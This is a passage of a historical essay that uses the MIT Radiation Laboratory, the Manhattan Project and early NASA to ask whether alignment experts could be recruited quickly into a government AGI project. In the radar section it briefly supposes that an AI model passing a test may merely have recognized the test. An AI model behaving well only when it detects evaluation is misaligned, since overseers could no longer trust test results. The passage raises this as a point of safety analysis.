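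Personal ties were not always enough to get a scientist released by his university. Ray Herb, a Wisconsin physicist whom Lawrence had recruited early, soon asked a colleague, Ragnar Rollefson, to join him. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson*, Rollefson remembered that the university's president refused, complaining that MIT already had too many physicists. This was before Pearl Harbor, and Rollefson did eventually join the laboratory.

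Alignment is a small field, so a respected researcher could probably recruit much of a team by telephone, as Lawrence did. But Lawrence had been pressing the government to mobilize scientists faster. An equally respected alignment researcher might think a government AGI project was a mistake and advise colleagues not to join, which would slow recruitment.

### Why nuclear physicists could build radar

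The organizers went to nuclear physicists because of the equipment those physicists used. A cyclotron keeps charged particles circling in a magnetic field and speeds them up with a voltage that reverses millions of times a second. Anyone who had built one knew about high-frequency power, large magnets and vacuum systems. A magnetron also makes electrons circle in a vacuum inside a magnetic field, but it turns their energy into microwaves, so the physicists had to learn a new use for familiar tools.

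They still had a lot to learn. Nobody in the United States had built a microwave radar, and most of the components did not exist. Moose had specialized in electric power, had never heard of radar, and ended up in the magnetron group, probably because of some training in high-voltage work. Asked decades later about being prepared for the job, Moose replied that hardly anyone had been. More experienced colleagues explained the devices, and there was a seminar every Monday evening. Because the techniques were new, older scientists had less of an advantage than usual, and the laboratory depended heavily on people who had recently finished their training.

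The laboratory also had help from people who already knew radar. Bowen stayed on as the British liaison officer, wrote the outline specifications for the night-fighter set and, in Baxter's judgment, had a profound influence on the laboratory's early development. Five large companies, including Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric, made the first components. The 30 physicists put together a radar in about two months, but they had an expert adviser, a proven transmitter tube and the help of five manufacturers' engineering departments.

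This counts against a strict version of the speed claim, that a program can make quick progress only by hiring people who are already specialists. An AGI project could similarly hire good machine-learning researchers and have a few alignment specialists teach them. Whether that would work depends partly on how quickly the newcomers could discover their mistakes. When the radar physicists switched on their first set, they could see whether the buildings across the Charles River showed up on the screen. An AI model that behaves well in a test may be aligned, or it may have recognized the test, and a newcomer could take much longer to learn to tell the difference.

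### What a research contract did

The government contracted with MIT for a laboratory instead of creating its own. MIT supplied the buildings, guards and bookkeeping, and paid the staff. The laboratory's leaders, few of whom came from MIT, decided what to work on after consulting the Army and Navy. At the end of the war, only one MIT professor sat on the steering committee. Baxter describes many wartime scientists as displaced persons who worked full time on a government project and had no other connection with the university that employed them.

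OSRD contracts reimbursed universities for the full cost of the work, including part of their overhead, meaning costs such as heating and accounting that don't belong to any one project. A university could therefore take on a project far larger than its own budget without risking its finances. MIT received $106.8 million in OSRD research contracts during the war, more than any other university, and nearly all of it went to the Radiation Laboratory. In return, the laboratory's contract gave the government ownership of anything invented there.

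Pay depended on a recruit's previous employer. Scientists on leave from a university received salaries linked to their university pay, while recruits from industry could command more. The university arrangement was simple and spared the laboratory from negotiating with each professor, but two people doing the same job might earn very different amounts. By 1942 administrators feared that morale would collapse and authorized merit raises for some staff.

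Academic leave made the decision to join easier to reverse. According to Caltech Archives' *Lee Alvin DuBridge Oral History Interview* (1981), DuBridge took leave from Rochester in 1940 and went back in early 1946. He became president of Caltech later that year. Most of the scientific staff also returned to universities. Until Pearl Harbor, DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close sometime in 1942, and he sold his house in Rochester only after the attack. Someone with that expectation would have been much less likely to give up a professorship for a permanent government post. The universities had to find substitutes for the teachers they lost. By 1945 people from 69 academic institutions were working at the laboratory.

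The NDRC also let work start before the paperwork was complete. MIT did not sign its contract until February 1941, about three months after the first group meeting and a month after the first radar test. The NDRC's chemistry division had likewise approved projects at 19 institutions on August 29, 1940, and scientists on campuses across the country had begun work by the start of the September term, before anyone had drawn up the contracts. Either Bush or Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's executive secretary, could approve a contract on the spot. Baxter writes that the same decision might have taken two weeks in a large department.

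Trust between institutions even helped the laboratory through a gap in government funding. In July 1941 Congress was late passing the annual appropriations, and the laboratory was at risk of not being able to pay its staff. MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to half a million dollars in salaries for the laboratory's key people. When that looked insufficient, Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who personally guaranteed another half million. Federal funds arrived soon afterwards.

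Security checks did not delay the first recruits for long. Baxter says nobody could start work for the NDRC without a government investigation, an oath and a signed statement that they had read the Espionage Act. Yet the first group meeting took place only twelve days after the lunch where many of the recruits learned what the work was. Moose remembered getting whatever technical information the job required while working at the laboratory.

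The NDRC members who set this up were also mostly outsiders, and they served without government pay. The OSRD grew to about 1,500 people, while tens of thousands of scientists worked under its contracts. The center did have some in-house competence, because Bush and his colleagues could tell which physicists were good and which projects were promising, but they had acquired that skill in universities and industrial laboratories.

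Baxter gives a reason to think the radar physicists would have achieved less if they had entered government earlier. Few outstanding scientists wanted government jobs in peacetime, because industry and universities offered better pay and more freedom. Those who did take such jobs worked in Army and Navy laboratories that risked being flooded with routine testing once a war began. A physicist who joined one of these laboratories in 1938 to be ready might have spent 1941 checking equipment for the fleet. The same could happen to an alignment expert whose agency had other urgent duties when an AGI project began.

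### Keeping the staff out of the Army

Congress passed the Selective Service Act on September 16, 1940, three days before Bowen showed the magnetron to the committee. The act drafted 1.2 million men for a year of training, according to *World War II Research*, a history from NIST, the federal standards agency. The laboratory was about to hire young men, so the draft would affect it from the start.

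At first the draft may have helped recruitment, because war research offered people facing it an alternative to military service as well as a scientific opportunity. Moose's local draft board had warned that a teaching assistantship would not earn a second year's exemption, and suggested a job designing electrical conduits for battleships at a Navy yard. Moose preferred the Radiation Laboratory, but could not tell the board members what the work was because they were not cleared to know.

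As the Army grew, the draft threatened to take the laboratory's staff, and the laboratory had to keep defending their deferments, which postponed a man's call-up because of his civilian work. In the spring of 1944, the Selective Service director for Massachusetts demanded fifty of its men. Compton protested to the Undersecretary of War, Robert Patterson, that morale had reached "an all-time low" and that the draft accounted for nine-tenths of his best colleagues' worries. Bush and the OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept the men. It lost more of its technicians, draftsmen and mechanics to the Army and trained women for the work. By the end of the war, about as many women held technical jobs of this kind as held secretarial and clerical ones.

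Germany did not give its scientists this protection. Its forces drafted them by the thousand, kept them in uniform even after hopes of a quick victory had faded, and released several thousand to the laboratories only in 1943. Baxter thinks that was too late to have much effect. Like the United States, Germany had many capable physicists and strong reasons to hurry, but its government was slow to put them to work.

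### From a rooftop test to a usable radar

The laboratory's first radar worked on January 4, 1941, two days ahead of the deadline the physicists had set themselves. It used one antenna to send pulses and another to receive the echoes, which was impractical on an aircraft. Using a single antenna required a switch that would protect the receiver from the outgoing pulse and then, within microseconds, let in the faint echo. Jim Lawson, one of the few recruits with much experience of amateur radio, had a workable version by January 10. DuBridge telegraphed Washington that they had "succeeded with one eye," meaning with one antenna.

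Detecting aircraft proved harder than detecting buildings, and the first attempts failed. On February 7 the rooftop set followed a small plane out to two and a half miles, and the news reached the Microwave Committee by telephone during a gloomy meeting in Washington. The first set to fly, on March 10, picked up other planes at distances of up to five miles. In June, seven months after it opened, the laboratory sent a set to England for comparison with the British equivalent. The two performed about equally well, because the American set's stronger transmitter offset the British set's more sensitive receiver.

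By then night-fighter radar mattered less, because Britain had beaten off the German air force by day, and submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them. The flights in March had shown, partly by accident, that the same equipment could detect a surfaced submarine from three miles away. In July 1941 another British scientist, Denis Robinson, came over to persuade the laboratory to concentrate on submarines, and DuBridge began to wind down the night-fighter project, which had been the laboratory's first priority.

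At the end of 1941, more than a year after the laboratory opened, the American armed forces had no American microwave radar in regular use. The laboratory had built experimental sets, but a factory could copy the physical design of one and still produce a radar that performed badly, so production models needed much more engineering. Army and Navy research groups considered their work done once a device passed a demonstration, while purchasing offices did not want equipment that was not ready for mass production. Nobody was responsible for supplying the small numbers the forces needed in the meantime. In September 1941 the NDRC had authorized a model shop, later the Research Construction Company, which began building sets by hand after Pearl Harbor. Five of these sets went with the American forces that landed in North Africa in November 1942.

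The laboratory had to work constantly at its relations with the armed forces. Before the British visit, both the Army and the Navy had thought they had little to learn from British radar. DuBridge later wrote that the laboratory did not wait for official requests and often had to do strenuous "selling" to convince the military that it needed a new radar set. Baxter adds that scientists struggled to find the right officers to talk to, and that an officer who understood a project might be at sea by the next visit. Liaison improved as the equipment proved effective, and by early 1945 about fifty officers were visiting the laboratory on an average day.

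Companies helped with components but were less enthusiastic about the laboratory doing engineering as well. When the Microwave Committee debated expansion after Pearl Harbor, some of its industrial members objected that the laboratory was intruding on their business and not equipped for engineering work. Alfred Loomis argued that the scientists should follow their inventions through to the battlefield, and the committee recommended increasing the technical staff severalfold. Moose, who dealt with the manufacturers' engineers every few weeks, remembered little rivalry and guessed that this was because the government owned the patents.

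The sets first made a difference in 1942. In January and February, Army planes without radar flew 8,000 hours and attacked only four submarines. The laboratory fitted ten bombers with hand-built microwave sets that winter, and on the night of April 1 one of these bombers detected a submarine from eleven miles away, flew to it and bombed it. The NDRC had approved the contract about seventeen months earlier.

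If an AGI project lasted only a year, a safety team that took seventeen months to change the systems in use would be too late, however quickly it was assembled. But part of the radar delay has no parallel in AI. The United States was at peace for most of that time, and a new training method or a new test for a model doesn't have to be manufactured.

### What the speed depended on

The magnetron was probably the most important cause of the laboratory's fast start. The US Army's own radar researchers had concentrated on microwaves in the 1930s because their director believed anti-aircraft guns needed narrow beams. With the tubes they had, they could detect a ship at 3,000 feet and a vehicle at only 250 feet. By 1936 they had reached a dead end and reluctantly adopted the Navy's methods. Thirty physicists with the same tubes might not have got much further in 1940. Alignment researchers have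 no comparable device to remove their main obstacle, so a team of them could assemble just as fast and still make slow progress.

Money and trusted recruiters would be easier to reproduce. The NDRC had its own funds, and Lawrence and Loomis had enough standing to persuade people to leave their other work. A government that decided to build AGI would presumably find the money, and could ask respected researchers to recruit others, if those researchers approved of the project.

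It is harder to judge how much the emergency helped recruitment. German bombers were attacking British cities while the laboratory was hiring, which gave physicists who ordinarily disliked military work a clear reason to do it. But the United States was still neutral, a university president could refuse to release a physicist, and the director kept a house in Rochester in case the project ended. Evidently, the laboratory did not need a declared war to recruit its first 30 people, or even its first 450. Aschenbrenner's forecast of an AGI project also assumes that something will have frightened Washington first, so comparable public alarm is plausible.

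The American laboratory could start late because Britain had started years earlier and supplied it with an invention, the magnetron, and an experienced adviser, Bowen. Baxter notes that the threat from Germany had brought British scientists and the armed forces together well before the war, and Bowen had learned radar in the British government's program. A defender of early placement can cite this history, but only part of Britain's early work took place inside the government, since the magnetron came from a university.

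## Recruiting for secret work when the best people are taken: the Manhattan Project

The Radiation Laboratory had first pick of the country's physicists, and by the end of 1942 many of the others were making plutonium in Chicago or separating uranium in Berkeley. That winter J. Robert Oppenheimer had to staff a new laboratory to design the atomic bomb, and nearly everyone he wanted already had a war job. He had to persuade them to leave for a place he could not name and work he could barely describe, and someone had to persuade their employers to let them go.

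### Why the bomb needed its own laboratory

Arthur Compton's chain-reaction laboratory in Chicago was called the Metallurgical Laboratory, a name that hid its purpose. Enrico Fermi's group came from Columbia and Eugene Wigner's from Princeton, and the staff grew to about 2,000 by 1944. Their main task was to learn how to use nuclear reactors to make plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. Designing the bomb was a sideline, which Oppenheimer ran with a few theorists at Berkeley. He relied on small teams at universities from Stanford to Cornell for measurements.

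The official history of the bomb laboratory, Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (1961), describes how this arrangement failed. By October 1942, the lack of a single location was seriously hampering even the basic measurements and would have made engineering work impossible. The NDRC's practice was to leave scientists on their own campuses, but bomb design needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers in daily contact. A physicist who had been helping from Purdue would now have to move with his family to a mesa in New Mexico.

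The planners badly underestimated how many people they would need. They first planned for 30 scientists, according to Atomic Archive's *Living at Los Alamos*. By the time Oppenheimer and two colleagues planned the buildings, they expected a scientific staff of about 100. Only about twenty research scientists came in the first group in mid-March 1943, and they found the laboratories unfinished, according to Seidel's *Oppenheimer and his staff arrive*.

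### Oppenheimer's recruiting tour

Oppenheimer began with the teams that had already been measuring nuclear properties for him at California, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue, which moved to Los Alamos mostly intact. They also brought equipment that the new laboratory could not have bought quickly in wartime. The Wisconsin team brought two particle accelerators, and another group took apart Harvard's cyclotron and shipped it west. Hawkins and colleagues thought work began much earlier as a result.

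A team at Princeton was free because its project had just been canceled, and its members all signed up together. Robert Wilson and his colleagues had been developing a method of separating uranium, but Ernest Lawrence, confident that his own method would do better, had shut it down. Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* quotes Wilson's description of a research team with plenty of spirit and technique but no problem to work on.

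One of them was Richard Feynman, then a doctoral student. In *Feynman on Los Alamos*, he recalled how Wilson had first recruited him for the uranium work. Wilson said that the project was secret and that he was not supposed to tell anyone, but he told Feynman anyway, confident that anyone who knew about it would join. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he started to think about Hitler getting the bomb first. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was doing calculations.

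Nobody had told Henry Smyth, the professor who ran the Princeton team, that Oppenheimer was taking it. Smyth complained to James Conant, who by then chaired the NDRC, and Conant set up a procedure in which he would first get consent from the head of any organization likely to object. Oppenheimer would then approach the scientist. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or General Groves, the Army officer in charge of the bomb program, would write to explain how important the move was.

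Even this did not always work. By Seidel's count, Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists, and 15 came. John van Vleck, who had helped assess the bomb's feasibility in the summer of 1942, stayed at Harvard, even though Conant was its president. Lawrence would not release Franz Kurie from Berkeley. Felix Bloch of Stanford came, then left to work on radar. Evidently the program had the highest priority in the country but no power to assign civilian scientists to it. It succeeded without more than half of the physicists Oppenheimer sought.

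Oppenheimer could say very little about the job until late February 1943, when he received a letter he could show candidates. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) described the work only as developing and making "an instrument of war", but stated that the President had given the project the highest priority. Oppenheimer could tell scientists something about the work, and a nuclear physicist could easily see why it mattered. Technicians and administrators had to accept an unknown job in an unknown place. Hawkins and colleagues report that they were the hardest to recruit, because the scientists' interest in the work largely made up for the isolation. Secrecy therefore seems to have been less of an obstacle to recruiting scientists than to recruiting technicians and administrators.

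### Uniforms and open discussion

Groves wanted a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. On January 30, 1943, Oppenheimer discussed the plan in New York with four physicists, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher of the Radiation Laboratory. Bacher remembered that Oppenheimer took some time to admit who would have final authority, and that the answer "horrified" them. They argued that the whole laboratory would have to follow a superior officer's orders on technical questions. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe had dealt with Army officers while working on radar, and both thought a military regime was too inflexible for research.

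Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists were united on this, and that some who had already agreed to come might change their minds. The February letter set out the compromise. The laboratory would be civilian, under a contract with the University of California, until at least January 1, 1944. After that, when the work became more dangerous, the scientists would be commissioned officers, but nobody who had joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

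Bacher agreed to run experimental physics, and at the same time submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. The Army later dropped the plan to militarize it because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, the expected problems with civilian management did not arise. The physicists had changed a basic decision about the laboratory before most of them worked there. They were able to because they were scarce and already had important work to go back to.

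Rabi would not move to Los Alamos. He was deputy director of the Radiation Laboratory, where radar work was already helping to win the war. He also had moral doubts, and objected that the project would make a weapon "the culmination of three centuries of physics". Oppenheimer replied to this objection on February 26. But Rabi did offer half his time, free of charge, for anything useful he could do, according to minutes of a March meeting in a 1983 collection of documents from Los Alamos National Laboratory. He had helped organize the Radiation Laboratory, and he persuaded Oppenheimer not to run the theoretical division while also directing Los Alamos. Bethe ran the division instead. Rabi kept his post in Massachusetts but had more say over how Los Alamos was set up than many people who moved there.

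The scientists also objected to compartmentalization, the military practice of telling people only what they need to know for their own task. Many had worked under it on other war projects and were convinced it did harm. Groves agreed to let the scientists talk freely to each other inside the laboratory, in exchange for a remote site and strict limits on contact with the outside world. He also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, so that no officer would control what scientists told their colleagues. Oppenheimer warned that if the scientists mishandled security, the Army would tighten it so much that many of them would leave.

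A weekly colloquium, which Bethe suggested and which started in May 1943, put this into practice. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend and get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems. Groves considered it a serious security risk but allowed it for morale, though he barred discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules, according to Seidel's *"Here's your damned organization chart"*.

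Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, thought this ban on discussing other sites would cripple the laboratory. Condon had been a senior research manager at Westinghouse, so he was one of the few people available who knew how to run a large laboratory. On April 26, about six weeks after the first scientists arrived, he resigned, telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer never found a real replacement and had to rely on scientists with little administrative experience and administrators who knew no science.

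Condon turned out to be partly right. In May a review committee noted that Los Alamos had learned of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, more or less by accident, and asked for better contact with the other sites. That summer the laboratory's governing board complained that it could not schedule work because estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive were vague and contradictory. Groves did not let Oppenheimer visit the plants in Tennessee until November. Yet the bomb program survived the loss of its deputy director, and open discussion within the laboratory probably did much to make up for its restricted contact with other sites.

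### Filling the lower ranks

The same committee recommended two additions to the original plan. Los Alamos should purify its own plutonium, which would take about thirty more chemists and technicians, and begin engineering the weapon at once, which would double the staff. From then on the working population doubled about every nine months.

The payroll grew at much the same rate. Salaries were about $50,000 in June 1943, $160,000 a year later, and $305,000 in June 1945, with the last figure including machinists and other shop workers who had switched to hourly wages. Raises were rare, so most of this sixfold increase must have come from hiring. These figures exclude soldiers, whom the Army paid. By July 1945 the chemistry and metallurgy division alone had almost 400 people, four times the scientific staff first planned for the whole laboratory.

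As at MIT, personal acquaintance worked best for senior appointments, because the laboratory needed few senior scientists and its members usually knew them already. Junior scientists were harder to find because the laboratory needed many of them and its staff could not recruit on campuses without revealing its existence. Late in 1943 it turned to intermediaries. Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, helped from Washington, and an official from the government's register of scientific personnel visited universities on its behalf.

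Oppenheimer also recruited within families. In February 1943 he asked the University of California to waive its rule against employing a husband and wife in the same department. He wrote that he needed secretaries, librarians and technicians, and that some of the wives were trained physicists. The university's president agreed eleven days later.

Housing limited recruitment almost as much as the shortage of people did. The Army had built for a small, settled community, and twice had to put newcomers up in a lodge fourteen miles away. By late 1944 the laboratory was offering machinists a bonus to come without their families. Pay was as uneven as at MIT, and technicians often made more than the younger scientists they worked beside. A plan for regular raises went to the Army in June 1943 but wasn't approved until the following February. Such poor conditions would normally drive staff away,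 but most of these people believed they were in a race with Germany.

### The British Mission

Britain was still ahead of the United States in bomb theory in the summer of 1942, but so many of its physicists and factories were busy with other war work that it could not attempt a program on the American scale. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to work together more closely, and Britain sent many of its bomb scientists across the Atlantic. The first two probably reached Los Alamos that December, according to the laboratory's own history, which was written in 1946 with access to the records. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos* gives a less likely account, in which a sizable group arrived that spring.

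The resident group had only about twenty members, including seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists and five specialists in explosives and their effects. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led it at first. The Americans placed its members throughout the laboratory instead of giving them a separate project, so they worked wherever there were gaps.

The British visitors also brought knowledge that the laboratory lacked. Most of its scientists were nuclear physicists with little experience of how fluids and shock waves behave, which had become urgent because one bomb design used explosives to squeeze a ball of metal. Geoffrey Taylor, a consultant from Britain, showed them that when a light material pushes on a heavy one, the boundary between them becomes unstable. This affected how they designed the bomb and interpreted the explosives tests. As at MIT, recruiting through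 acquaintances had produced a staff with similar training, and outsiders had to supply the missing skill. An AGI project that recruited through a few well-known alignment researchers could have similar gaps.

### Drafted scientists

The average age of the scientific and technical staff was under thirty, so the draft threatened most of them. As at MIT, nobody could tell the draft boards what the work was. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors, including a small but highly trained group at Los Alamos.

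The Army got around its own rule by drafting the young scientists and then assigning them back to their old jobs as soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment. At first the detachment had about 300 places for all the Manhattan Project sites. In November 1943, the laboratory learned that it could also have soldiers who were finishing an Army technical training program at universities. The administrators foresaw trouble in having soldiers and civilians do the same work under different rules, but the draft was taking the young civilians they would have preferred to hire.

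By May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment's members at Los Alamos had college degrees, and a few had doctorates. Their complaints were much as the administrators had expected. Civilian scientists lived at Los Alamos with their wives and children, while married soldiers got no family housing, and security rules kept their wives from moving even to nearby towns. Many soldiers worked late in the laboratory and still had to report for barracks duties. Promotion was the only material reward for good work, and for months the laboratory and the commanding officer had no settled policy on it. Unlike Condon, who had resigned, soldiers could not leave, so the detachment is poor evidence of what a program could do without a draft.

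### Hiring companies instead of individuals

Most people who worked on the bomb built and ran the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and never saw Los Alamos. Groves found them by hiring companies that already employed engineers and knew how to recruit construction workers.

In late 1942 Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the plutonium plants. DuPont knew little about nuclear physics, and its directors worried about the dangers and remembered the public anger over its profits from explosives in the First World War. They agreed to do the work at cost plus a fee of one dollar, with the government covering the risks. DuPont then moved experienced engineers from its other work. One of them, Crawford Greenewalt, who had helped bring nylon into production, became its liaison with the Chicago physicists. Many of the physicists resented the company because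 they had expected to design the reactors themselves. DuPont staff learned to run a reactor on a pilot model in Tennessee while others built the full-scale ones at Hanford in Washington State. The construction force at Hanford reached about 45,000 in 1944.

Other companies did the same for uranium. Tennessee Eastman, which made chemicals and film materials, ran the Oak Ridge plant that used Lawrence's separation method. Many of its operators were local women just out of high school, who learned to keep the dials in the right range without knowing what the machines were for. Union Carbide ran another plant there. At Los Alamos, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto coordinated plutonium chemistry.

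This was late recruitment on an enormous scale, and it shows that a government can quickly acquire an industrial organization. It is much weaker evidence that a government can quickly recruit scarce experts, because a few dozen nuclear physicists at Chicago could explain the principles to DuPont engineers who already knew how to build chemical plants. A government that hired an AI company in this way would also get the company's alignment staff, but it would still have nobody of its own to check their work.

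### The shortage of 1944

Los Alamos first planned to use a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the summer of 1944, measurements at the laboratory showed that this would not work with reactor-made plutonium. The metal gave off so many neutrons of its own that the chain reaction would start before the pieces came together, and the bomb would fizzle. The only way to use Hanford's plutonium was implosion, in which explosives compress a ball of the metal from all sides at once. Implosion had been a backup until then, but in August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around it and created two new divisions.

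Abandoning the plutonium gun freed some chemists and physicists, but not nearly enough. Physicists were in especially short supply, according to Atomic Archive's *Taking Care of Business*. That autumn Conant sent Los Alamos as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare, hired every civilian machinist he could find, and arranged for more soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment. Bacher and two other senior laboratory staff also recruited at the other Manhattan Project sites, bringing back civilians from Chicago and Oak Ridge and technical soldiers from New York and Oak Ridge.

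Some of the newcomers were very senior. Fermi arrived from Chicago in September and became an associate director. Samuel Allison, a former director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, followed in November and took over much of the scheduling. Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, came to turn laboratory models into things a factory could make.

Oppenheimer also found a whole organization with time to spare. A group at the California Institute of Technology had almost finished developing military rockets and had its own workshops, test ranges and purchasing staff. From November 1944 it took on detonators, explosive parts and test drops of dummy bombs, while its members stayed in California. Coordination was poor at first. By spring 1945 both sides were complaining that they did not understand each other's responsibilities, and they set up a liaison office and regular flights.

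These transfers worked because different parts of the war effort needed their scientists at different times. Chicago had finished most of its reactor design by late 1944, just as Los Alamos became desperate for people, and the rocket group was moving from research to production. Conant knew about all these projects and had authority or influence over most of them. He could not have moved people this way if every project had peaked at once.

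Only two of the scientists whom Hawkins and colleagues name in the original Los Alamos group came from federal laboratories, which is strong evidence against the idea that a program's experts must already hold government posts. But most of the others had spent a year or more on radar, reactors or uranium separation, usually under government contract, and many were used to secrecy and deadlines. Los Alamos could recruit late because the country had started to mobilize its physicists in 1940, and the laboratory usually took them from other war projects. If alignment experts were as scarce when an AGI project began, the project would have to take them from the companies and institutes that were checking other AI systems.

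### Clearance after arrival

In principle, everyone on the project needed a security clearance, as at the Radiation Laboratory, but the Army did not let the checks hold up people it needed. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes a policy of weighing the risk a person posed against what they could contribute. Groves later explained that clearance decisions had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

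The clearance procedure at Los Alamos was slow, particularly in the first months. In September 1943 the laboratory got approval to supplement it, where necessary, by having members vouch for one another's loyalty. This suited a staff who had mostly recruited each other, but it also meant that people were often vouching for their friends.

Émigrés had much better prospects than in 1940, when Vannevar Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the uranium committee. Bethe, who had left Germany after the Nazis dismissed him, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Edward Teller from Hungary, Emilio Segrè from Italy and Victor Weisskopf from Austria were there at or near the start. The Army often ran a second, more thorough check on scientists who had recently come from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control, but it generally kept those it needed. Leo Szilard was the main exception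 to this welcome. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking for him to be interned as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused, and Szilard stayed at Chicago under surveillance.

Oppenheimer's case was the hardest. He had never joined the Communist Party, as far as the project's leaders knew, but he had given money through it until the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former members. Oppenheimer had been working on the bomb for more than a year with only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos.

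On June 29, 1943, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating suspected Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Pash wrote that Groves could replace Oppenheimer at once or train a deputy to take over, but Pash preferred to bring Oppenheimer to Washington, warn him that the government knew about his past, and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. He reasoned that Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation and the honor that success would bring.

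Groves went to Los Alamos, and on July 15 he directed that Oppenheimer be cleared. A few days later, back in Washington, he ordered the clearance issued without delay, regardless of what Oppenheimer's files contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project." By then Oppenheimer had been running the laboratory for about four months. Groves wrote afterwards that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. The most important fact about wartime vetting may be that the officer who decided whether to accept the risk would also have to answer for any delay to the bomb.

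The Army made up for some of this by controlling people closely after they joined. Los Alamos staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. The travel rules lasted until the autumn of 1944. From December 1943, censors also read the staff's mail.

### The price in espionage

These controls did not stop at least two physicists from giving the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a Communist, had joined the British bomb project in 1941. He came to America with the British Mission and worked on the theory of implosion at Los Alamos from August 1944. He was passing information to Soviet intelligence by 1942 and continued until 1949, according to Atomic Archive's *Recruiting the Staff*. The Americans had not investigated him thoroughly, because they relied on Britain's assurance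 that its scientists were cleared.

Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard physics student when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, and the Army later drafted him into the Special Engineer Detachment. That October, while on leave in New York, he offered to spy for Soviet intelligence and described what he knew about implosion. He was never prosecuted, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, when the government released decoded Soviet messages.

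The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949. Estimates of the time the spies saved vary, but a year or two is common. Soviet scientists could have designed a bomb themselves, and they still had to build reactors and find uranium.

Slower vetting might have caught Fuchs, since the British authorities had a record of his Communist past in Germany. It would probably not have caught Hall, who decided to spy only after he had been at Los Alamos for months. It might well have excluded Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, though historians have found no good evidence that he ever spied. So haste did harm the project, but waiting longer for clearances would have prevented only part of the damage.

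A bad hire would be a greater risk to an AGI project than to the Manhattan Project. Fuchs and Hall could only describe the bomb, and building one still took a large industry. Someone who copied a trained AI model's files would have the finished product, and the recipient would need only enough computers to run it. That makes it riskier to let people start work before their security checks are complete, and strengthens the case for clearing a reserve of outside experts in advance.

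## Government staff and contractors: NASA from 1958 to Apollo

The Manhattan Project and the Radiation Laboratory started with almost no technical staff of their own. NASA, by contrast, opened in October 1958 with about 8,000 people inherited from NACA, the older flight-research agency. So it started with something like what defenders of early placement want for an AGI project, a large body of experts already on the government payroll.

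### The people NASA took over

NACA had hired its engineers to study aircraft, and they moved into spaceflight gradually. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, Robert Gilruth and others at the Langley laboratory had been studying how to put people into space since 1952. The laboratories stepped up this research after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. By early 1958 the chairman of one NACA committee estimated that about 55 percent of the agency's activity already applied to spaceflight, according to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, part of the official history of NASA's first crewed program, Project Mercury.

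Maxime Faget, also at Langley, had worked out that the best shape for a first spacecraft was a cone with a blunt end that would act as a heat shield. In the summer of 1958, before NASA opened, Gilruth took a team to Washington to turn such ideas into a plan and a budget. That September, NACA people held six of the eight seats on the panel that set the guidelines for crewed flight, according to *Development*, another part of the Mercury history. Anyone who joined NASA from outside in 1959 arrived after others had chosen the shape of the capsule and the rocket to launch it. For Mercury at least, the influence claim looks right, because most of the people who wrote the plan already worked for the government.

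NASA got its large rockets by taking over part of the Army. Wernher von Braun and his colleagues had built the V-2 missile for Germany, then moved to the United States and worked for the Army, most recently in Huntsville, Alabama. In early 1959, Herbert York, a physicist in a senior research post at the Pentagon, thought the American space program was a "mess" and that moving von Braun's team to NASA would improve it. *Moonport*, the official history of the Apollo launch sites, explains that neither the Army nor the Navy needed such large rockets. On July 1, 1960, 4,670 Army civil servants became NASA staff, and their organization became the Marshall Space Flight Center. They brought early work on Saturn, the family of rockets that would carry Apollo.

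The third group came from outside the government, from the Canadian aircraft company Avro. In early 1959 Canada canceled the Avro Arrow, an advanced fighter aircraft, and the company dismissed its engineers. Jim Chamberlin, Avro's chief of technical design, contacted people he already knew at NASA. Global News reported that NASA recruiters were in Canada within weeks, hundreds of engineers applied, and NASA initially hired 25. According to SpaceQ, Chamberlin knew how to build several copies of an aircraft, which was useful to a group made up largely of researchers. John Hodge, another Avro engineer, became one of the first flight directors. So NASA also recruited outside experts late and promoted some of them to senior posts, although it was lucky that a whole engineering team had just lost its jobs.

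### From 45 people to a space center

NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, approved the plan for a crewed spacecraft on October 7, 1958, and gave the job to a new Space Task Group under Gilruth. It began with 35 people from Langley and 10 from NACA's laboratory in Cleveland. Gilruth had asked for most of them by name, and Langley released everyone he wanted except one electrical engineer. When Gilruth kept asking for more people, Langley's director, Floyd Thompson, made him also take one person Thompson wanted to lose for each one he requested.

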